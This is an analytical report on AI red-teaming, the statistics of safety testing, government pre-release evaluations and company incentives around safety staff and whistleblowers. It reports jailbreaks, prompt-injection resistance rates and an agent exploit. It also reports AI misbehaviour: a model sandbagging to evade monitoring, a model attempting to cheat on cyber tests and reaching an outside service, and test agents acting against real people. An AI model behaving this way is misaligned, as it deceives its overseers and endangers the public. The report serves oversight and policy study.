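Developers have no agreed way to carry out red-teaming or report it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review by Feffer and colleagues of research and recent industry exercises, found that the exercises often had a vague purpose and differed in what they examined, who did the testing, and which decisions the results informed. The reviewers thought companies might well use red-teaming effectively in private, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

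*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still reported no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming. It based this on earlier work, so it shows that the criticism persisted but adds no new measurement of the practice. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) builds on Feffer and colleagues to make the more political argument that announcing red-teaming lets a company answer public concern by pointing to work already under way.

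OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains one of the fuller recent accounts, and it still has gaps.

| Step | What OpenAI published about testing GPT-5.6's safeguards | What its account leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Some scenarios, for security reasons |
| Recruiting testers | The UK AI Security Institute and four private organisations | Names of the four |
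| Access and time | An inside view of the safeguards; for the private testers, more than a month from 3 June 2026 | Hours each team worked |
| Recording failures | The institute got past the cyber safeguards in every round | Number of failures |
| Rating them | Criteria for the most serious kind | How many failures met the criteria |
| Fixing | The company addressed all the private testers' findings before launch | What it changed for each one |
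| Retesting | Before-and-after figures for one attack that OpenAI's own automated testing found | Figures for the outsiders' findings |
| Deciding on release | An internal advisory group made a recommendation using a fuller, confidential report | How much remaining weakness the company would accept |

Accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 describe kinds of faults and repairs but give no failure rates after the repairs. Companies also choose different measures. VentureBeat compared system cards and found that Anthropic gave a figure for how much less Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved than an earlier model, while OpenAI published no equivalent for GPT-5.

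OpenAI says it withheld details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep its methods private, but not to omit how many serious failures the testers found and how many remained when retested.

### What a clean result means

Let r be the true share of uses in which a product fails. If n tests are independent and represent real use, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on r at the value where that chance falls to 5 per cent:

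(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 per cent, so a product with a billion uses could still fail 300,000 times. To bring the limit down to 1,000 failures in a billion uses, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

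A test of 10,000 replies can easily miss a problem. For example, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy, before any safeguards outside the model acted. At that rate, a billion replies would include about 86,000 violations, but a random sample of 10,000 would contain none about 42 per cent of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which most are not. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each worded in 100 ways, and the model handles every wording of a situation the same way, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests. The limit then rises to 3 per cent, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

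Testers' requests also differ from those of ordinary users. Testers write in the languages they know and imagine the customers they expect, so they may miss a failure that is common among people unlike them. Red-teamers deliberately try to cause failures, so a system can fail far more often for them than for the public. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests do not represent average traffic.

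OpenAI used a more representative method to get its harassment figure. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, had the new model regenerate the last reply, and used software to label the results. When it tested the method on the previous model, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. That is good accuracy for this purpose, but old conversations cannot include the new things people will do with a more capable model.

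A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring. A week after publishing it, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### People who want the product to fail

The 3/n limit applies to people who use a product normally and occasionally hit a fault, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack chooses the requests most likely to work and keeps trying.

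In one set of automated tests, Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in outside material 99.79 per cent of the time, up from 96.23 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts at the lower rate, and in about 330 at the higher rate. This is a real improvement, but software can make 330 attempts quickly, and an attacker who learns from each one would need fewer.

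An attacker may also find a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. After that, most attempts may succeed, and the attacker can share the method with others. The average failure rate from before the discovery is then of little use. It is more useful to know how much time and skill the discovery takes, and whether the company would notice someone working on it. OpenAI's test of repeated attacks on Astra partly reflects this, since the model passes only if it stays safe through every attempt in the series.

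### Faults that developers fixed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models by agreement with their developers. Their work is some of the clearest evidence in AI governance that outside scrutiny has changed a product.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an outsider control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. But CAISI had been testing the released product, so customers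 had been using it with the flaws in place.

In the other case, testing began before release. From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in repeated rounds, and OpenAI made changes after each one. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to correct its product settings, change how it enforced its policies and retrain some of its monitoring software. By the end, a successful attack required sophisticated methods, and developing it set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account.

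Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers examined several versions of the safeguards for models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched some of the faults they found. In response to one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attack, because a patch would have stopped only that example.

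| Testing | What testers found | What the developer did | Result of a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May–August 2025 | More than a dozen reported weaknesses | Product, enforcement and training changes | No rate published; AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Two flaws, exploitable about half the time | Fixed them within one business day | Not published |
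| AISI and CAISI on Claude's safeguards, by September 2025 | Several ways past them | Patches and one redesign | Not published |
| OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-5.6, before July 2026 | An attack that succeeded on 10 per cent of cyber tasks | Added safeguards | 0 per cent |

The GPT-5.6 figures come from a search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the model solved 83 per cent of the tasks under the attack, almost the same share as without the attack, so the fall to zero was due to the safeguards. But this was a retest of one known attack, and the 3/n limit applies here too. Zero successes in 300 tasks, for example, would be compatible with a success rate of 1 per cent.

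Most of these accounts come from the developers, who choose which cases to publish. NIST, the US standards agency, says CAISI's work led the companies to make concrete improvements, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. AISI's account is better evidence because AISI did the testing and gave its own judgement of OpenAI's progress. Nobody has measured how many attacks on real people the fixes prevented.

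### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. In one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. In the other, finding one took more than seven hours and required a new method. A novice would need far longer, so the roughly fortyfold increase could stop many people who are merely curious or careless.

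The comparison covers two systems and one of the best-defended kinds of misuse. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available methods, and some models were much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably safer, and capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. The effort and money a developer put into its defences seemed to matter most, which suggests that companies could do much better if they had a reason to.

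The institute's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 were less encouraging. Its testers often developed universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse within hours. They could see the safeguards' inner workings, and cyber misuse is hard to separate from legitimate security work, so this doesn't show that safeguards had become worse since 2025. Still, a criminal group or a hostile state could easily spare a few hours of expert time.

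Testing before release matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot patch copies they have already downloaded.

### Releasing a model with known weaknesses

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

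The decision was defensible. AISI has broken every system it has tested, so a developer that had to show no jailbreak existed could release nothing. OpenAI argued that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, that its safeguards would interrupt the chain somewhere, and that broad access would help defenders repair their own systems. But it defended its cyber safeguards partly by arguing that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and that having to trick the model separately each time would wear an attacker down. A universal jailbreak that works throughout a long task removes much of that obstacle.

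The tests also gave a faint warning of another problem. AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol attempt to cheat in 12 per cent of its cyber test samples. During one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service and triggered a security alert at the institute. That same month, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which this model took part. A rule against releasing a model that behaves worse than its predecessor would not have blocked the release, because GPT-5.5 had attempted to cheat slightly more often, in 15 per cent of samples. Delaying the launch would not have prevented the break-in either, because it started in OpenAI's test environment.

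In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and was able to resume most testing around the start of October. Greater isolation makes such tests safer for the public, but it can also make them less like the conditions in which people will use the model.

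### Access by invitation

Testers also have limited time. The private testers had about five weeks with GPT-5.6 before its launch, and METR had ten working days with Claude Mythos 5.1. Government testers sometimes get no access before release, because AISI has no legal power to demand it.

In September 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that later testers can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed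 them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days.

The episode was short, but it showed that a third party could interrupt an arrangement that had produced most of the published fixes. Britain's AI minister has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. A law could guarantee AISI's testers access to a model, but it would be harder to compel the weekly meetings and custom-built test versions that made the 2025 work with OpenAI productive.

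### Red-teaming compared with an audit

Larkfield's auditor could measure the gap between men and women but not explain it. A red team might find the cause in an afternoon by submitting pairs of applications that were identical except for a two-year career break. It would still need employers' records to learn how many women had lost interviews, so Larkfield would benefit from both an audit and a red team.

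An audit starts from stated criteria, though these need not include a pass mark, as in New York's version. A red team is not limited to such criteria, so it can find faults that nobody thought to write one for, but its report alone cannot establish whether a product has passed or failed. The report normally goes to the developer, who can release the product despite a serious fault unless a law, contract or company policy attaches a consequence to the finding.

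Few developers have bound themselves in advance to delay a release if testing finds serious dangers. For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ and every other company it graded a D+ or lower. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached danger threshold to a release decision, and it urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group. A developer could announce which findings would delay a launch before testing begins, but California's fines for breaking a published safety framework discourage such precise promises.

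## Organisational incentives: budgets, authority and protection for staff who object

A tester who finds a serious fault a week before launch can only report it. The person who sets the launch date decides what happens next, and that person's interests may differ from the company's.

Suppose Larkfield's product manager will earn a $40,000 bonus if the next version of the hiring software ships in March. In February an engineer discovers the career-gap penalty, which would take two months to remove. If there is a 25 per cent chance of the fault coming to light, the company's expected loss is $625,000, so it should pay the $500,000 for the repair. But approving the repair would cost the manager the whole bonus, and if the fault came to light two years later, the manager might be working on another product. The engineer earns nothing for the discovery and may annoy the person who writes her performance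 review.

Companies have tried to close this gap with reserved resources, the power to delay a release, pay that depends partly on safety, and protection for staff who object. Most of the evidence on the results consists of interviews and single cases.

### What responsible-AI staff report

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of the interviewees did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some volunteers didn't know how to present it in a performance review. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. Some staff used the prospect of press coverage to push for action, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

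Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at large technology companies. Launch dates were a recurring obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model. Performance targets were also a recurring obstacle. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to show that leaving a feature unrestricted would cost more than restricting it, and never saw anyone produce such proof. The intern also had three bosses in three months, and such frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on.

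The responsible AI staff depended on relationships because few had the authority to require anything. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Others identified the most influential person on a team and made sure that person attended the presentation. The staff worked closely with interested teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so the scrutiny a product received depended partly on who was building it.

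Neither sample is representative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure in their jobs.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found progress since 2023, including specialised jobs and more routine fairness testing. Yet more than 120 of the studies, old and new, mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Startups had particular difficulty finding time for it. The review is good evidence of which obstacles staff see, but it provides little evidence of which remedies work, because only two of the studies ran controlled experiments.

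### Reserved resources and OpenAI's 20 per cent

A safety team with its own budget does not have to ask a product manager for time or equipment. Computing power is often the scarcest resource in research on advanced AI. A useful promise of computing power would state how much the team will get, when, and who can take it back.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company never defined how to calculate the 20%. One source gave several possible readings, which the table expresses as shares of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023.

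| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 per cent spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent. Managers set its allocation every quarter, as they did for every other team, and routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, a *New Yorker* investigation in 2026 put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

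In the first year, that amount would have been consistent with the last reading, which shows how little the promise committed OpenAI to. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, so the team never reached the later years. Its co-leader Jan Leike resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing shares in the company. They disagreed on whether the shortage began before or after the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Still, Leike's public complaint supports their main claim, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the time that they wanted to emphasise testing models in development. This change of research strategy may have been sensible, but it doesn't explain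 the refusals before the team closed.

OpenAI later accepted a large increase in computing use for another kind of safety work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring the company introduced when it paused some training in August 2026 adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required. This is additional computing power, so the figure isn't comparable with a fifth of the company's total capacity. Managers may find it harder to cut resources for monitoring that runs alongside a model than for a research team, because they would have to switch the monitoring off visibly instead of refusing a request for chips.

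### Decision rights and Anthropic's Trust

An organisation can also give the power to delay a release to someone who doesn't answer to the product team. This power is most useful if that person sees the test results in time to act on them, loses nothing by delaying a release, and cannot be removed for doing so.

Anthropic tried to create such independence at a level above its managers. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company created a special class of shares that lets a group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect some of its directors. The Trust was to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements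 meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company.

By October 2026 the Trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one of those four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. Until the trustees filled the seat, Amodei's side would have won a three-to-three split with the Trust's directors.

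Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters through a single share, while the Trust elects most of the board. Outside investors who want faster launches therefore cannot vote out directors who resist. They can still sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt staff who own shares.

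The Trust is a weaker check on the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Of the three directors loops lists as the Trust's choices, one is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and none is an AI safety researcher. A board may need experienced executives, but they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to judge whether a model was dangerous.

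*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop some company decisions. Its governing agreement is not public, and there is no known case of the Trust delaying a release. In February 2026, with the Trust in place, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous development. The trustees may have influenced other decisions in private, but outsiders cannot check.

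At OpenAI, people whose money or labour the company needed could override its formal safeguards. Its non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the staff rebelled, the company rehired him within days, and several directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. OpenAI's charter had also committed it to stop competing with another developer that came close to building safe, human-level AI first. According to the *New Yorker* documents that Tech Brew describes, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, discovered as Microsoft's 2019 investment closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger this commitment required.

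### Pay and promotion

A safety bonus would give Larkfield's manager a personal reason to approve the repair. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study had been advised that getting the chief executive to adopt fairness as a main company target would have "changed everything".

Microsoft has tied part of its senior executives' pay to cybersecurity. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials, and a government review blamed avoidable errors at the company. Microsoft then told Congress that, from July 2024, cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus. It also made security part of every employee's performance review.

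Such a link can be weak. For the year to June 2024, before the new formula began, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got. This reduced his total pay by roughly 6 per cent from what he would have earned, but it still rose by 63 per cent on the previous year, to about $79 million, mostly because of share awards that rewarded him for the company's growth.

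It is unclear whether the change made Microsoft's products more secure. In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, which an earlier patch had failed to fix completely. One attack doesn't prove that the bonuses failed, since there might have been more attacks without them, and no comparable company kept its old bonus formula for comparison.

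The choice of target matters as much as the amount. If Larkfield paid managers for completing reviews, it would get more reviews, but paying them for having few reported faults would teach staff to keep quiet. It could instead hold back part of the launch bonus for two years and pay it only if no serious fault emerged that the team had known about before release. This would require honest records of what the team knew, which would give engineers' written objections some force. Deng and colleagues found that some companies now count good documentation in performance reviews, which has encouraged staff to write it.

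### Agreements that discourage speaking

Staff who object need to know they can keep their jobs and the pay they have already earned. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. The agreements also barred them from acknowledging this clause. After Vox reported the terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. An unenforced clause can still keep people silent, and some of Kahn's sources gave their shares as a reason for staying anonymous.

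Companies have since written more about protecting objectors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75 per cent for its culture of speaking up. The evidence was two sentences, one allowing anonymous internal reports and the other stating that employees could raise imminent threats with government agencies. The assessors noted the lack of detail. Their score measures what xAI promised, which may differ from how it treats staff who object.

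### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations in more detail.

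Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety.

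The public evidence does not show which account is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and OpenAI may also have applied that rule more harshly because their work was inconvenient. To judge this, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and evidence of how OpenAI treated product staff who had shared similar material. OpenAI holds most of this evidence and has reasons to keep some of it private.

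The case reveals a practical problem for employees whose jobs include talking to outside evaluators. If the line between helping an evaluator and leaking is unclear, a cautious employee will share less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for these dismissals. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious.

OpenAI did continue with outside scrutiny, as the three had urged. On 16 November it announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on discussions with employees.

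### Whistleblower rules in California and Illinois

California's SB 53 has protected some staff at frontier developers since January 2026. It forbids developers to punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They can sue if the developer retaliates.

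SB 53's special protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law, noted that most existing whistleblower protections apply to all of an organisation's employees. An engineer on a product team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people staff can report to. Korbak says he was talking to METR as part of his job, so the act might not have helped him even if it covered his role.

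Illinois's whistleblower protections begin in January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, sending monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. California's SB 53 already requires a similar process, although the firm presents Illinois's as an advance. Illinois also lets staff use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* adds that developers must tell every employee about their rights, either by posting a notice or by writing to them once a year. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

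Quarterly summaries of staff concerns may be the most useful part of these rules for release decisions, because they let a concern bypass a manager who wants to launch. But they may arrive too late, since a concern that an employee raises in January could reach the directors in March, after a February release.

### Evidence from fraud cases

Neither state appears to offer whistleblowers a reward, although the best evidence from other industries suggests money helps. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17 per cent of them to light. In health care, where a federal law often entitles whistleblowers to a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41 per cent, against 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so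 rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, with the ranges allowing for cases with missing information. At least 87 per cent seemed to have moral motives, and money was part of the motive in 27 per cent of cases, though rewards were rarely available. Half first reported to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80 per cent had done so by their last report, which suggests that many found the internal channels inadequate.

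All 30 got attention, and most were famous. The sample leaves out people who complained without effect or decided not to complain, so it can't show that protection makes reports more likely. Beri and Baker also credit the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though some of that misconduct might have come to light anyway.

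Copying the Commission's rewards, which are 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty, would achieve little under the AI laws. California's largest fine is $1 million, so the reward would be at most $300,000. If a researcher would lose $2 million in shares on dismissal, and thinks dismissal is 60 per cent likely, her expected loss is $1.2 million, four times the largest reward. Protecting her shares would help her more than the reward would, though the reward would matter if the fine were much larger.

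### Competition against customers, courts and insurers

A company may have all four protections and still decide that competition prevents it from slowing down. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow frontier development unilaterally. It also argued that it would lose to rivals if it didn't use AI to improve its own AI. The same pressure could explain why OpenAI gave scarce chips to products before safety research.

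Companies sometimes slow down despite competition, however. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and accepted the burden of more monitoring, while Anthropic, according to Constantin, saw no need to pause. Public attention after the break-in had probably made continuing as before seem worse for OpenAI than a delay. On this view, internal incentives are strongest when something outside the company has already made safety valuable to it.

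Customers can build support for fixing faults they care about. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support after customers visibly asked for it. Staff also used upcoming regulation to argue for resources. But customers have less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers. An employer might like Larkfield's old rankings, and the rejected women have no contract with Larkfield.

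Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books was 1,500 times California's maximum fine for breaking a safety framework. A court case over an AI accident would be less predictable, because the victims might have to prove that a particular fault caused their injury. No company could fully compensate the victims of the worst catastrophes, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent them.

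Insurers could turn the uncertain cost of a future lawsuit into a yearly premium. They might charge a developer less if outsiders tested its models, as property insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. They can also refuse to cover the risk. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business without cover may demand that its AI supplier pay for any harm, or may go ahead uninsured. There is no good public evidence yet that an insurer's terms have changed a frontier model.

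If the company paid the premium from a central budget, Larkfield's manager could still ship in March, however high the premium was. The manager would have a reason to care about the premium if it came out of the product's own budget and fell when the team fixed the fault.
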